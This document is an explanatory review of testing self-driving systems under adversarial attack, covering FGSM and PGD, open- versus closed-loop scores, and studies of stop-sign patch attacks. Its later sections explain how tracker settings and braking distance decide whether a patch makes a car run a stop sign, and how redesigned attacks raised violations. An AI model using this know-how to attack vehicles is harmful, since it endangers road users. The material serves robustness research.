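# Real-time evaluation of autonomous systems under adversarial attack

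## What does it mean to test an autonomous system in real time?

Autonomous systems are machines that sense their surroundings and act on them without a person directing each move. Self-driving cars are the most studied kind; others include drones and warehouse robots. Real-time evaluation under adversarial attack measures what such a machine does when someone deliberately interferes with its inputs, surroundings, messages or timing while it runs. It combines two older areas of research. Machine-learning researchers have long known that small, deliberate changes to an image can make a neural network misread it, and they have mostly measured this on stored pictures. Control engineers work with machines whose outputs change what they sense next, and whose correct answers can come too late to be useful. A car under attack has both problems, and published tests differ a good deal in how much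 of each they include.

### The control loop

As a self-driving car approaches a stop sign, a camera records a frame, and a neural network finds the sign in it and outputs the sign's position and size. This step is called perception. A tracker links the detection to those from earlier frames, so the sign stays on record even if the detector misses it once. Planning software then chooses a path and speed that will stop the car at the line, a controller turns the plan into steering and braking commands, and the actuators (the brakes, motor and steering gear) carry them out. The car slows down, the next frame shows the sign from closer by, and the cycle repeats. *SoK* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2022), a review of 53 papers on attacks and defenses for driving software, also lists localization, which estimates where the car is, and prediction, which estimates where other road users will go.

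End-to-end systems combine these steps in one trained model that maps sensor data to a trajectory or to control commands. Shen and colleagues found that industry mostly used separate modules, because engineers can debug them and add safety rules more easily. *Securing (vision-based) autonomous systems* (Lopez Pellicer, Angelov and Suri, 2025), however, describes a trend toward end-to-end designs. With separate modules, a tester can check whether the detector found the sign. An end-to-end model may have no such intermediate output, in which case the tester can score only the driving.

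Every step also takes time. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (Nguyen, Lee and Husain, 2026) gives timings for a small research car that follows a track. Its camera takes 30 frames a second. Software crops each frame to its lower half, resizes it to 224 by 224 pixels and passes it to a neural network, which outputs a single point on the road ahead. A controller converts that point into a steering command, and the motors receive a new command every 50 milliseconds. The network has to finish within 33 milliseconds to keep up with the camera, and the whole process from image capture to motor has to take less than 100 milliseconds for stable control.

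These limits are deadlines. Latency is the time a computation takes, and slack is the time left before the deadline. In three consecutive log entries from the research car with no attack running, processing took between 17 and 22 milliseconds, leaving roughly 11 to 16 milliseconds of slack. The car moves at 1 to 2 meters per second, so it travels at most 20 centimeters during a 100-millisecond delay. At 50 kilometers an hour, it would travel 1.4 meters in the same time.

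### Attacks and threat models

An adversarial attack is a deliberate change to a system's inputs, surroundings, messages or timing, chosen to make it fail. *AD²* (Sahu, Hazra and colleagues, 2026) defines this formally for driving. Given sensor inputs x₀, x₁, …, x_T over time and control outputs y₀, y₁, …, y_T, an attack is a function Ψ that replaces each input x_t with Ψ(x_t), such that the resulting outputs disrupt safe driving. This definition usefully judges an attack by its effect on driving rather than on the network's prediction for a single image. However, it is too narrow for attacks on timing, because a delayed frame has the same pixels as the original and differs only in when it arrives.

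A threat model sets out what the attacker knows, can touch and wants. The standard vocabulary comes from Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. A white-box attacker has full knowledge of the model. A black-box attacker has little or none, though the attacker may be able to submit inputs and observe the outputs, and gray-box attackers fall somewhere between. As for aims, an integrity attack makes the system produce wrong outputs, while an availability attack keeps it from producing timely ones. (Attacks on privacy form another class, with less bearing on how a car drives.)

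White-box assumptions favor the attacker, but Vassilev and colleagues defend them as a way to test a system against the worst case. In the literature that Shen and colleagues reviewed, 66.7% of attacks were white-box and 9.3% were black-box. In the same sample, 96.3% of attacks targeted integrity and none targeted availability, so researchers began studying timing in driving systems rather late.

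The threat models in two recent studies differ widely. Nguyen and colleagues assume that the attacker has already broken into the vehicle, knows the model completely, and can alter network traffic, software and timing, but cannot tamper with the hardware. Sahu and colleagues assume that the attacker cannot query the driving model and has to prepare the attack on a substitute or use a fixed manipulation. A success rate from one study is therefore weak evidence about the other, even when the target in both is a camera-based driving system.

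### Where an attack enters the loop

The point of entry determines what access an attacker needs. An attacker who changes the scene needs no access to the car. Vassilev and colleagues describe how researchers misled a sign classifier by putting black and white stickers on road signs. Nguyen and colleagues projected false lane lines onto their track. Shen and colleagues cite a case in which a drone held a board in the air so that a detector using LiDAR, a laser scanner, missed the vehicle in front.

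An attack on the sensor directs a signal at the instrument without changing the scene. Lasers can add false points to a LiDAR scan, and fake satellite signals can shift a GPS position. Sound can disturb the motion sensors in a camera's stabilizer and blur the picture. An attacker with access to the software can instead change the digital input, the pixel values that pass from the camera to the network.

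An attacker can also target the internal state, the list of numbers that the software derives from its sensors, such as the car's speed, its offset from the lane center and the positions of nearby vehicles. In *Real-Time Evaluation of Autonomous Systems under Adversarial Attacks*, Mohan, Xie and colleagues (2026) perturb a state of 97 such numbers, assuming that an attacker has already bypassed or compromised perception. An attacker can also overwrite the control message after the network has computed it correctly. Finally, an attacker can disrupt timing without altering any data, by delaying frames, dropping them or flooding the processor with requests.

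Research has not covered these points evenly. In the sample of Shen and colleagues, 63.0% of attacks changed the physical scene, 27.8% targeted a sensor and 11.1% required access to the car's computers or software. An attack can also fall into more than one category. When Nguyen and colleagues used the car's own processor to compute an attack on the digital input, the frame rate fell by 68.5%. That drop combines the effect of the altered images with the processing needed to compute them, so an attacker who computed them elsewhere would not cause the same slowdown.

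### Worst-case changes and random ones

Sensors also fail without an attack, and rain or low sun can spoil an image as thoroughly as an attacker can. Sahu and colleagues simulate the acoustic attack on a camera by blurring its images, and a rough road might produce a similar blur. But rain and rough roads occur in ordinary driving, so a tester can estimate their risk from enough of it. An attacker chooses the place, the moment and the change, and an average over ordinary driving gives little information about that choice. Vassilev and colleagues likewise exclude ordinary design and implementation flaws from the scope of adversarial machine learning.

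Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, showed why changes chosen by an attacker have much more effect than random ones. A simple model multiplies each of n inputs by a weight and adds up the results. The attacker may change each input by at most ε, the perturbation budget. If the attacker changes every input by ε and matches the sign of each change to the sign of its weight, the changes add up and the sum moves by εmn, where m is the average size of a weight. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out. Their average effect is zero, and for weights of equal size their typical effect is only εm√n. A color image of 224 by 224 pixels has about 150,000 input values, so the chosen changes move the sum about 390 times as far as random changes typically do.

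Neural networks are not simple sums, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they behave enough like them for the same trick to work. Their fast gradient sign method (FGSM) is

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y))

Here x is the original input, y the correct answer, θ the model's parameters and L the loss, a number that grows as the model's answer gets worse. For each input value, FGSM computes whether raising or lowering it would increase the loss, then moves it by the full budget in that direction.

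In one experiment, a network trained on handwritten digits misclassified 89.4% of FGSM examples. Training the same kind of network on images with random noise of the same size only reduced the error to 86.2%, while training on FGSM examples reduced it to 17.9%. Good performance in noisy conditions is therefore weak evidence of resistance to attack.

FGSM takes one step, which is the best possible step only if the loss changes in a straight line. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes several smaller ones. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write it in essentially this form:

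xₖ₊₁ = Π(xₖ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, xₖ, y)))

PGD repeats the FGSM calculation with a small step α, and after each step the projection Π brings the result back within the budget if it exceeds it. Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of five images and found that the final losses clustered closely. They conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better, but acknowledged that isolated, more damaging changes might exist. PGD is therefore a demanding test, but passing it does not prove that a system is safe.

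An attack's settings matter as much as its name. Mohan and colleagues use PGD with a budget of ε = 0.05 and ten steps of 0.01. Those steps could add up to 0.10, so PGD can use the whole budget, and the projection keeps the change within it. Nguyen and colleagues report ε = 1 with ten steps of 0.01 from a random start. Those steps can move an input value by at most 0.1, a tenth of the budget, so most of the change to the image comes from the random starting point. FGSM with the same ε moves every value by the full amount, so in this set-up PGD is not simply a stronger version of FGSM. The units of ε also matter, because a budget of 1 on that study's scale corresponds to roughly 57 of a pixel's 255 brightness levels, which a person would notice. This kind of budget does not describe a sticker, which changes a few pixels by a lot and leaves the rest alone.

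### Three properties behind the word "real-time"

Researchers use "real-time" to describe quite different tests. The tests can differ in whether the inputs are live or recorded, whether the outputs feed back into the vehicle, and whether the test pauses while the system computes.

Live inputs come from sensors during the test and can include glare, gaps and misalignment. Running a model on these inputs as they arrive is called online inference, and the model does not have to control anything. Mohan and colleagues, for example, ran their models on live data from a moving car without passing the outputs to the car's controls.

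In an open-loop test, the tester scores the system's outputs, but they do not affect what the system senses next. For example, if the test replays a recording in which a human driver braked at a stop sign, a planner that ignores the sign will still receive images from a car that is stopping. In a closed-loop test, the outputs move the real or simulated vehicle, so the same planner would drive into the junction and have to respond to whatever is there.

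The clock is the easiest part of a real-time test to overlook. *Synchrony and time-step*, a documentation page for the open-source driving simulator CARLA, describes two modes. In asynchronous mode, the default, the simulated world keeps running without waiting for the driving software. In synchronous mode, it waits for the software to respond before moving on. Sahu and colleagues used synchronous mode, with steps of 0.05 seconds, for reliability and precision, but this mode does not penalize slow software. In *Think at 5 Hz, Act at 20 Hz* (2026), a full step of the driving software, including test overhead, took 58 milliseconds, longer than the 50-millisecond simulation step, yet the simulated car still received a fresh command at every step. Benchmarks on recorded driving can also hide delay. The model in *DriveWLA* (2026) needs 970 milliseconds per plan at its chosen setting, during which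 a car at 50 kilometers an hour travels more than 13 meters.

| Kind of test | Inputs | Do outputs move the vehicle? | Does the clock keep running? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset benchmark | Recorded | No | No |
| Live test without control | Live | No | Yes, but a late output has no effect on the car |
| Synchronous simulation | Generated during the test | Yes, in simulation | No |
| Road test | Live | Yes | Yes |

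A dataset benchmark has none of the three properties, and most of the field has relied on tests that do not cover the whole vehicle. Shen and colleagues found that 90.5% of the works they reviewed measured effects on a single component, such as a detector, and only 25.4% measured effects on the driving. They attributed this to convenience. *A Taxonomy of System-Level Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) identifies a limitation of component tests, which is that a successful attack on a model does not always make the vehicle fail.

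Even so, offline benchmarks are convenient because they need no vehicle, track or crew. They also have no deadline, so a tester can use attacks that require heavy computation. Nguyen and colleagues estimate that ten-step PGD takes about 23 times as much computation as an ordinary pass through their network. That is a serious burden on a moving car, but a tester working with stored images only has to wait longer.

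Offline tests are also easy to repeat. The tester can run the same frames with and without the attack, and any difference in a deterministic model's output must come from the attack. To approximate this repeatability on their track, Nguyen and colleagues held the lighting within 5%, cleaned the surface, monitored temperatures and began each 13-second run with five seconds of normal driving for comparison. They completed ten runs per attack. Offline tests are also safer, because a missed stop sign in a recording puts no one at risk. Researchers can therefore try full-strength attacks on high-speed scenes that would be too dangerous to stage on a road.

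## What can a test show if the system never takes the wheel?

An open-loop test compares the system's output with a reference, which in driving research is usually the path the car actually took. The tester gives the system the sensor data up to some moment, asks for a plan covering the next few seconds, and measures how far the plan lies from that path. The scoring is the same for recorded and live data, except that with live data the tester has to wait for the car to drive the rest of the path. In both cases, the system starts each new plan from the car's true position, however bad its previous plan was.

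### Two ways to score a path

The usual scores are average displacement error (ADE) and final displacement error (FDE). For a plan with T points, let p̂ₜ be the planned position at step t and pₜ the position on the reference path. Then

ADE = (1/T) · Σₜ ‖p̂ₜ − pₜ‖

FDE = ‖p̂_T − p_T‖

where the double bars mean straight-line distance. Many papers report the same kind of distance as "L2 error".

Suppose a car drives straight ahead, and a plan with four points drifts to the left of the car's path by 0.1, 0.4, 0.9 and 1.6 meters. The ADE is 3.0 / 4 = 0.75 meters and the FDE is 1.6 meters. A plan that stays 0.75 meters to the left of the path has the same ADE but an FDE of 0.75 meters.

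Both scores ignore the direction of an error. A plan that ends 1.6 meters inside the oncoming lane gets the same FDE as one that stops 1.6 meters early. They also penalize safe plans that differ from what the human did, as *NAVSIM* (2024), a benchmark for driving software, points out. *Realistic Adversarial Attacks for Robustness Evaluation of Trajectory Prediction Models* (2025) lists maximizing these same scores, ADE or FDE, among the common objectives of attacks on models that predict paths.

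### An attack on a moving car's predictions

The study by Mohan and colleagues, mentioned earlier for its live test without control, used these two scores. Their vehicle was an Audi Q8 with a LiDAR, six cameras and a precise positioning unit, running the driving software Autoware. Autoware's outputs supplied the 97 numbers that describe the car's situation:

- four for the car's own motion (speed, acceleration, turning rate and heading)
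- three for the lane (offset from its center, heading relative to it, and curvature)
- eighty for the ten nearest road users within 60 meters, with eight numbers each, including position, speed, size and class
- ten validity flags, which mark whether each of the ten slots holds a real object or is empty

A model uses these numbers to predict 20 future steps of position, heading and speed. The training data came from UrbanIng-V2X, a set of recordings made at intersections in Ingolstadt, Germany, at ten frames a second. If the predicted steps have the same spacing, each prediction covers two seconds.

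Mohan and colleagues compared three models. Two learned by behavior cloning, which means training a network to reproduce the driver's path. One of these was a plain network with two hidden layers, and the other was a transformer that handles each nearby road user as a separate item. The third model had the same structure as the plain network but used generative adversarial imitation learning, in which a second network tries to tell the model's paths from human ones. "Adversarial" here refers to the training, not to an attack. Each model ran at three crossings under three conditions (no attack, FGSM and PGD), which makes 27 configurations.

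Without an attack, ADE was between 0.049 and 0.068 meters and FDE between 0.043 and 0.085 meters. FGSM raised the FDE to about 1.9 meters in eight of nine cases and to 2.95 meters in the other. PGD raised it to between 5.3 and 8.0 meters:

| FDE under PGD, in meters | Crossing 1 | Crossing 2 | Crossing 3 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 5.30 | 7.99 | 5.88 | 6.39 |
| Transformer | 6.80 | 5.36 | 6.81 | 6.32 |
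| Adversarial imitation | 5.85 | 7.97 | 5.27 | 6.36 |

PGD did about three times as much damage as FGSM with the same budget, probably because it can change direction as the error grows. Both attacks try to increase the squared error, but FGSM takes a single step that enlarges the model's existing error. That error is only a few centimeters and may not point in the direction where the model is most sensitive.

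The table gives little evidence that the models differ in robustness, although the paper concludes that their architecture and the structure of the state critically influence it. Each model has the lowest error at one crossing, and their mean errors differ by only 7 centimeters. Mohan and colleagues report neither the number of frames nor any measure of spread, so it is unclear whether the differences at a single crossing exceed chance. Even without an attack, the same model's error varies at the same crossing (0.048, 0.056 and 0.066 meters for the plain network at crossing 1), probably because each configuration ran on different frames. The differences between models may therefore be partly due to different traffic situations.

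None of this changes the main finding, because the gap between centimeters and meters is far too large. A model can predict a path almost perfectly and still be meters off when each input is changed by at most 0.05, so accuracy on clean data is a poor measure of resistance to attack.

### How large is a change of 0.05?

Mohan and colleagues applied the same ε to raw values in different units. Assuming the usual units, 0.05 is less than 0.2 kilometers an hour for speed and 5 centimeters for position, but for curvature it turns a straight road into a bend with a 20-meter radius. A car that followed this false bend at 36 kilometers an hour for two seconds would end up 9.7 meters from where it would have been on the straight road. Part of the large FDE could therefore come from the model responding sensibly to a false description of the road. Mohan and colleagues plan to attack groups of inputs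 separately, which would show how much each group contributes.

Some of the attacked states are impossible. An object's class is a whole number and a validity flag is either 0 or 1, but the attack can change class 2 to 2.05 or an empty slot's flag from 0 to 0.05. A simple input check would catch such values. A fairer test would leave classes and flags unchanged and scale ε to each of the other quantities, for example to the normal error of the sensor that measures it. It would also include random changes of the same size, which this study did not, to separate the effect of a well-chosen change from the model's general sensitivity.

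The choice of score also affects how strong an attack appears. The attack searched for a large displacement, and the test then measured displacement. An attack designed to cause a collision might shift the path by only half a meter, toward a cyclist, and look much weaker in the table.

A test in which the system does not control the car cannot show whether the Audi would have left its lane. The paper leaves closed-loop tests and latency to future work. It is also unclear how much of the scored data was live, because the paper describes inference on the moving car but states that all experiments used sequences from UrbanIng-V2X.

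### Errors that grow and errors that fade

Once a system controls the car, each error becomes part of its next input. A simple model shows how much depends on what the system does with that input. Let eₜ be the car's distance from the lane center at step t. At each step the system adds a new error b and removes a fraction k of the existing one:

eₜ₊₁ = (1 − k) · eₜ + b

Suppose a driving system adds an error of b = 5 centimeters at each step and runs ten steps a second. If it removes a fifth of the car's offset from the reference path at each step (k = 0.2), the offset levels off at b/k = 25 centimeters. If it corrects nothing (k = 0), the car is 5 meters off after ten seconds. If it treats its own drift as the start of a turn and extends it (k = −0.1), the car is more than 8 meters off after three seconds. An open-loop test puts the car back on the reference path before every prediction,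 so it records an error of 5 centimeters in all three cases.

*Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning* (Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2023) describes a learned planner that chose the same lane as the human driver but, once it controlled the simulated car, extrapolated its own errors and left the road. Adding the car's past motion to the inputs of one version of this planner raised its open-loop score from 69 to 72 out of 100 but lowered its closed-loop score from 51 to 38. Past motion helps predict what a human driver will do, but when the planner is driving, that history includes the planner's own mistakes.

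*On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models* (Codevilla, López and colleagues, 2018) distinguishes random errors, which make a car weave slightly around its path, from a steady bias to one side, which eventually causes a crash. An attacker who can push the steering in the same direction on every frame produces this bias.

Small driving errors can also compound in traffic. In *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) describe a planner that drives slightly too slowly and makes about 2% less progress over four seconds. On a whole route, the car may miss a green light, wait through the red and eventually run out of time. They call this the snowball effect and offer it as a possible explanation, which they have not tested.

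Replanning can reduce the harm from an attack. *Robust Trajectory Prediction against Adversarial Attacks* (2022) connected a planner to prediction models under attack and reported fewer collisions and departures from the road with closed-loop planning than with open-loop planning. Open-loop error under attack can therefore overstate the danger as well as understate it.

### Do open-loop scores predict driving?

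Codevilla and colleagues trained 45 models to steer in the CARLA simulator and tested each at several stages of training. They compared each model's squared steering error on recorded driving with the share of trips it completed when it steered the car itself. In a town and weather that the models had not seen, the magnitude of the correlation was only 0.39, on a scale from 0 (no relation) to 1 (perfect). Two models had similar errors, but one crashed in every trial and the other completed most of them.

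The correlation rose to 0.54 when the test recordings included moments in which noise had pushed the car off course, and to 0.77 with two extra cameras facing left and right. Both additions test the model on views that a good driver rarely sees. Switching from squared to absolute error raised the correlation to 0.61 on the original recordings. Adding up errors over time should expose a steady bias, but it did not improve the correlation. These figures leave out the half of the models with the worst offline scores, and narrowing the range of scores this way tends to lower a correlation.

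Dauner and colleagues found an even worse match between open-loop and closed-loop scores in nuPlan, a simulator built from 1,300 hours of real driving. Its open-loop score rewards planned paths that stay close to the human driver's over eight seconds, while its closed-loop score rewards progress, comfort and safety.

| Planner | Open-loop score | Closed-loop score, reactive traffic |
|---|---|---|
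| PDM-Open, a small learned network | 86 | 54 |
| IDM, a car-following rule from 2000 | 38 | 77 |
| PDM-Closed, which simulates 15 variants of IDM and picks the best | 42 | 92 |
| PDM-Hybrid, which adds a learned correction to PDM-Closed | 84 | 92 |

PDM-Hybrid changes only the part of the plan beyond two seconds. The simulator's controller ignores that part, so PDM-Hybrid drives exactly as PDM-Closed does but scores twice as high in the open-loop test. An attack that changed only the end of a plan could likewise raise the FDE without affecting the driving. This probably does not explain the results of Mohan and colleagues, because their ADE under PGD was about half to three-fifths of the FDE, roughly the ratio expected if the error grew steadily from the first step.

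Later benchmarks kept the recorded data but changed the score. *NAVSIM* takes one four-second plan, simulates a car following it, and checks the outcome:

PDMS = NC × DAC × (5·TTC + 5·EP + 2·C) / 12

The whole score is zero if the car causes a collision with another road user (NC = 0) or leaves the drivable area (DAC = 0). The remaining terms reward a safe time to collision (TTC), progress along the route (EP) and comfort (C). Across 151 planners, this score matched closed-loop results better than nuPlan's distance-based score did, both overall and for each type of planner. However, the simulated traffic does not react to the car, and the planner never has to respond to the results of its plan.

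Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues (2025), in *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving*, added a partial test of recovery. Before the test, they generated artificial camera views from positions around the point the human driver reached after four seconds. They then scored the planner again from those positions, giving the most weight to those closest to where its first plan ended. Across 83 planners, this two-stage score explained 80% of the variation in closed-loop scores, compared with 70% for the best single-stage score. ADE had almost no correlation with closed-loop scores.

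In one check, Cao and colleagues separated the effect of position from that of image quality. A camera-based planner scored 62.3 on real images and 61.0 on artificial images from the same positions, but 44.2 on artificial images from the displaced positions. Most of the loss therefore came from being off the human path. But the 83 planners in the correlation study received perfect information about their surroundings, so the 80% figure may not hold for systems that drive from cameras. Cao and colleagues make no claim about real vehicles.

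More recent comparisons suggest that open-loop error can identify very bad models but cannot rank good ones. Yu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DriveE2E*, tested the same models in open loop and in closed loop at simulated copies of 15 real intersections. The model with by far the largest L2 error, 8.36 meters, was among the worst drivers. But the model with the smallest error, VAD at 0.89 meters, had a driving score of 62, while UniAD, with an error of 1.08 meters, scored 78. The driving score is the percentage of the route that the car completes, multiplied by a penalty factor for each infraction.

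Wang and colleagues collected published results on Bench2Drive, a set of 220 short closed-loop routes in CARLA. For seven models, they report a rank correlation of −0.36 between L2 error and driving score (p = 0.43), but the seven pairs they print give about −0.14. The correlation should be negative if smaller errors go with better driving. With only seven models, it would need a magnitude of about 0.79 to be statistically significant, so this result cannot rule out a moderate relation.

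The NAVSIM score had a correlation of 0.90 with the driving score across eight models. The main exception was SafeDrive, which had the best collision score but came fifth in driving, apparently because its caution led to penalties for slow driving. Progress predicted the driving score better than collision avoidance did (0.83 against 0.45). *iPad* (2025) reports a similar pattern within a single system. Across 20 training checkpoints, its open-loop collision scores correlated negatively with closed-loop driving. *iPad* suggests that traffic which cannot react may distort those scores. These results are a concern for attack research, where collisions are often the most important outcome.

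Closed-loop scores also have faults. Wang and colleagues note that one model's driving score can vary by about 5 points between runs, and *Comfortably Stuck* (2026) questions whether Bench2Drive's comfort check, borrowed from other benchmarks, still measures what it should. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a survey, treats even the NAVSIM score as proxy evidence and recommends testing on both real recordings and a reactive closed-loop benchmark.

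### What changes under attack

These seven studies examine the relation between open-loop and closed-loop scores for models that make ordinary errors, and none includes an attack. An attack could weaken the relation, because an attacker who maximizes ADE selects the errors that raise that score most, whether or not they matter for driving. To find out whether it does, researchers would have to run the same attacks on the same models in both kinds of test and compare the damage.

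A few attack studies contain parts of such a comparison. *AdvDO* (2022) attacked a prediction model and measured the effect on two planners, both open-loop and with a new plan every half second. *ReasonBreak* (2026), which attacks driving models that put their reasoning into words, also reports both settings but defines success differently in each. In the open-loop test, the attack succeeds on a scene if any one of N attempts works. If each attempt had an independent 5% chance, 20 attempts would give a success rate of 64%. In the closed-loop test, *ReasonBreak* subtracts the deviation that occurs without an attack, and the attack succeeds only if the remainder, averaged over several consecutive steps, is above a threshold. A lower success rate in the closed-loop test would not by itself show that the car had recovered, because it could reflect the stricter definition.

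## Why can an attack fool the detector and leave the car's behaviour unchanged?

A component-level result measures one part of a driving system, such as the share of frames in which a detector misses a stop sign. A system-level result measures the whole vehicle, such as the share of approaches on which the car crosses the stop line. Researchers who attacked stop signs usually justified their work by the danger of a car running the sign, but they measured only the missed frames. In *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023), a different group from the Wang and colleagues who compared benchmark scores, measured both for the same attacks. They found that a detector could miss the sign in many frames while the car still stopped every time. Nguyen and colleagues cite this result as a central motivation for testing on hardware.

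### Missed frames without a missed stop

Wang and colleagues tested three published attacks, RP2, SIB and FTE, which add a printed pattern to a stop sign so that a detector overlooks it. They ran five combinations of these attacks with four detectors, which were Faster R-CNN and three versions of YOLO, a family of faster detectors. They could not obtain the source code, so they rebuilt two of the attacks and used sign images supplied by the third attack's developers. Their copy of RP2 fooled its detector in 61.0% of frames within 30 feet, close to the 63.5% in the original paper.

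They printed the signs at full size, placed them at the roadside, and filmed them from the driving lane. The footage covered distances from 45 meters down to 4, divided into nine bands. They ran each detector on at least 400 frames per band to measure its detection rate in each.

The driving took place in a simulator called SVL, which stores the sign's position and can therefore supply a perfect detection in every frame. Wang and colleagues deleted these detections at random, at the miss rate they had measured from video at that distance. If the detector had missed 60% of frames in a range of distances, the simulated car lost each detection there with a probability of 60%. The remaining detections went to a tracker, a planner from Baidu's Apollo driving software, and standard controllers for speed and steering. Because the miss rates came from filming a real print with a real camera, the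 result did not depend on how well the simulator could draw the pattern.

The car approached at 25, 30 and 35 mph (40 to 56 km/h), with ten runs per speed from different starting positions. Averaged over distance, the five combinations made the detectors miss 71.2%, 53.3%, 53.1%, 41.0% and 5.2% of frames. Wang and colleagues report no stop-line violations with any combination, although the true rate could still be as high as 26% after ten runs without a violation.

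### What the 71.2% includes

The highest figure is for RP2 against YOLOv2, but much of it is not due to the attack. It is a simple average over the nine distance bands, and YOLOv2 never detected even the unaltered sign beyond 20 meters. Five of the bands therefore count as almost complete successes for the attack, although the detector would have missed the sign anyway.

Between 10 and 20 meters, YOLOv2 detected the altered sign slightly more often than the unaltered one (76% against 71% of frames in one distance band, and 35% against 31% in the other). The attack reduced detection only within 10 meters. A car at 25 mph that brakes hard, at 6 m/s², needs about 10 meters to stop, so it would have had to start braking before the attack had any effect. Part of the gap between missed frames and missed stops therefore comes from how the component score was calculated, rather than from the tracker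 or planner.

The main results give zero violations at all three speeds, but a later comparison leaves out RP2 at 30 and 35 mph because it covers only cases in which the car never ran the unaltered sign. This casts some doubt on the RP2 results at those two speeds, so the evidence for RP2 is clearest at 25 mph.

### How a tracker bridges missed frames

The tracker is the other part of the explanation. *Fooling Detection Alone is Not Enough* (Jia, Lu and colleagues, 2019) had already described how it protects a car from scattered missed detections. A typical tracker starts a record of an object, called a track, only after the detector has found the object in H consecutive frames. It deletes the track only after R consecutive frames without a match. Until then, it estimates the object's current position from its earlier position and speed, and the planner continues to treat the object as present.

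Jia and colleagues cite a recommended setting equivalent to 0.2 seconds for H and two seconds for R, or 6 and 60 frames at 30 frames a second. They concluded that an attack designed only to hide an object would need to succeed in more than 98% of frames (59 out of 60), which no published attack had come near. Even at a 98.3% miss rate, the detector would miss 60 given frames in a row only 36% of the time if misses were independent.

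The protection the tracker provides depends on its settings and the car's speed. A car needs a distance of v²/(2a) to stop, where v is its speed and a its deceleration. At 35 mph (15.6 meters per second), hard braking at 6 m/s² takes about 20 meters, and gentler braking at 3.4 m/s² takes about 36. At that speed, the car moves 0.78 meters between frames if its camera runs at 20 frames a second.

Suppose the tracker already has the sign on record when an attack begins to make the detector miss 90% of frames, independently of each other. If R = 6, six misses in a row erase the track. The detector misses any given six frames in a row 53% of the time. Six frames cover less than 5 meters of road, so the attack has several chances, and the probability of at least one such run in twenty frames is 97%. If R = 40, the attack needs forty misses in a row, and the detector misses any given forty frames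 only about 1.5% of the time. Forty frames also cover 31 meters, so the run would have to begin about 52 meters before the line to erase the track by the time hard braking has to start. The same miss rate can therefore make the detector almost useless or have almost no effect on the car, depending on R.

A printed pattern, however, is on the sign from the start, so the tracker may never have started a track. The attack then succeeds if it prevents H consecutive detections until it is too late to brake. The tracker makes this easier because it ignores isolated detections. With H = 4 and a miss rate of 50%, the detector finds the sign in all four of any four given frames only 6% of the time.

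In the tests of Wang and colleagues, the tracker had always registered the sign before the car reached its braking point. For example, when they tested the SIB attack against YOLOv3 at 30 mph, where braking takes about 15 meters, the detector still found the sign in 90.4% of frames between 15 and 20 meters away. They regard misses closer than the braking distance as negligible, because a car that has not begun to brake by then cannot stop in time. That seems right for a car that has not yet seen the sign. If the car is already braking and the tracker has a short memory, a long series of misses could erase the track, and the result would depend on what the planner does next.

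### The stretch of road that matters

These limits define a critical range, from where the detector can first find an unaltered sign to where the car has to start braking. Wang and colleagues redesigned the attacks to work in that range and repeated the test. In the six combinations of attack and speed they compared, violations rose from zero to between 10% and 100% of runs, an average increase of about 70 percentage points.

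The filmed results for FTE against YOLOv5 show how little of this change appears in the average miss rate:

| Distance to the sign | Unaltered sign missed | Original attack | Redesigned attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4–5 m | 0% | 9% | 17% |
| 5–10 m | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 10–15 m | 0% | 0% | 4% |
| 15–20 m | 0% | 0% | 47% |
| 20–25 m | 1% | 12% | 93% |
| 25–30 m | 11% | 52% | 100% |
| 30–35 m | 48% | 96% | 100% |
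| 35–40 m | 75% | 100% | 100% |
| 40–45 m | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Average of the nine bands | 26% | 41% | 62% |

At 35 mph, the car ran the stop sign in none of ten trials with the original attack and in all ten with the redesigned one. The most important difference was at 20 to 25 meters, just before the car has to brake hard, where the detector's miss rate rose from 12% to 93%. The car crosses those 5 meters in about six frames. At 25 mph, where the car can wait to brake hard until about 10 meters from the line, the redesigned attack caused no violations, and a further modified version caused one in ten trials.

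The average can even rank attacks in the wrong order. RP2 averaged 71% and caused no violations, while the redesigned FTE averaged 62% and caused violations in every run at 35 mph, although the two attacks were tested on different detectors and so are not directly comparable. Even an unaltered sign would score 26% on YOLOv5 by this method. A component test would be much more informative if it reported miss rates by distance, alongside those for an unaltered sign, and marked the braking distance for each speed.

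Wang and colleagues also attribute the weak effect on driving to the design of earlier attacks. Researchers had optimized the patterns for sign sizes drawn evenly from a fixed range, which includes far more close-ups than a camera sees on a real approach. A sign's apparent size s is inversely proportional to its distance, and a car at constant speed covers the same distance between consecutive frames. Wang and colleagues derive from this that the number of frames at size s is proportional to 1/s², so a sign appears at twice the size in only a quarter as many frames. Correcting the size distribution alone raised violations by only about 20 percentage points on average, so it explains just part of the gap.

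### How far the zero holds

Wang and colleagues tested the original FTE attack on YOLOv5 at 35 mph with other braking and tracker settings. It caused no violations with hard braking under any of the three tracker settings, but caused them in 20% to 50% of runs with gentler braking. Its average across all six combinations was 18%, compared with 98% for the redesigned attack.

Tracker memory does not explain the violations with gentler braking. A tracker with R = 40 did no better than one with R = 6, though ten runs are limited evidence. This is probably because the car had to begin braking at 36 meters and the detector never found the attacked sign beyond 35, so there was no track to keep. Some of these violations might have happened even without the attack, because YOLOv5 found the unaltered sign in only a quarter of frames between 35 and 40 meters. The comparison does not include the unaltered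 sign at these settings.

In the same study, an earlier attack on pedestrian detection, which used a printed T-shirt to hide its wearer, did cause collisions, in 47% of runs on average. Against YOLOv5, the collision rate rose from zero at 25 mph to 60% at 35 mph. This fits the critical-range account, because between 15 and 25 meters the T-shirt made YOLOv5 miss its wearer in about 37% of frames, while the original sign attack caused misses in at most 12%. Wang and colleagues' finding therefore applies to particular stop-sign attacks under particular braking and tracking assumptions, and the general claim that earlier attacks had no system-level effect is too broad.

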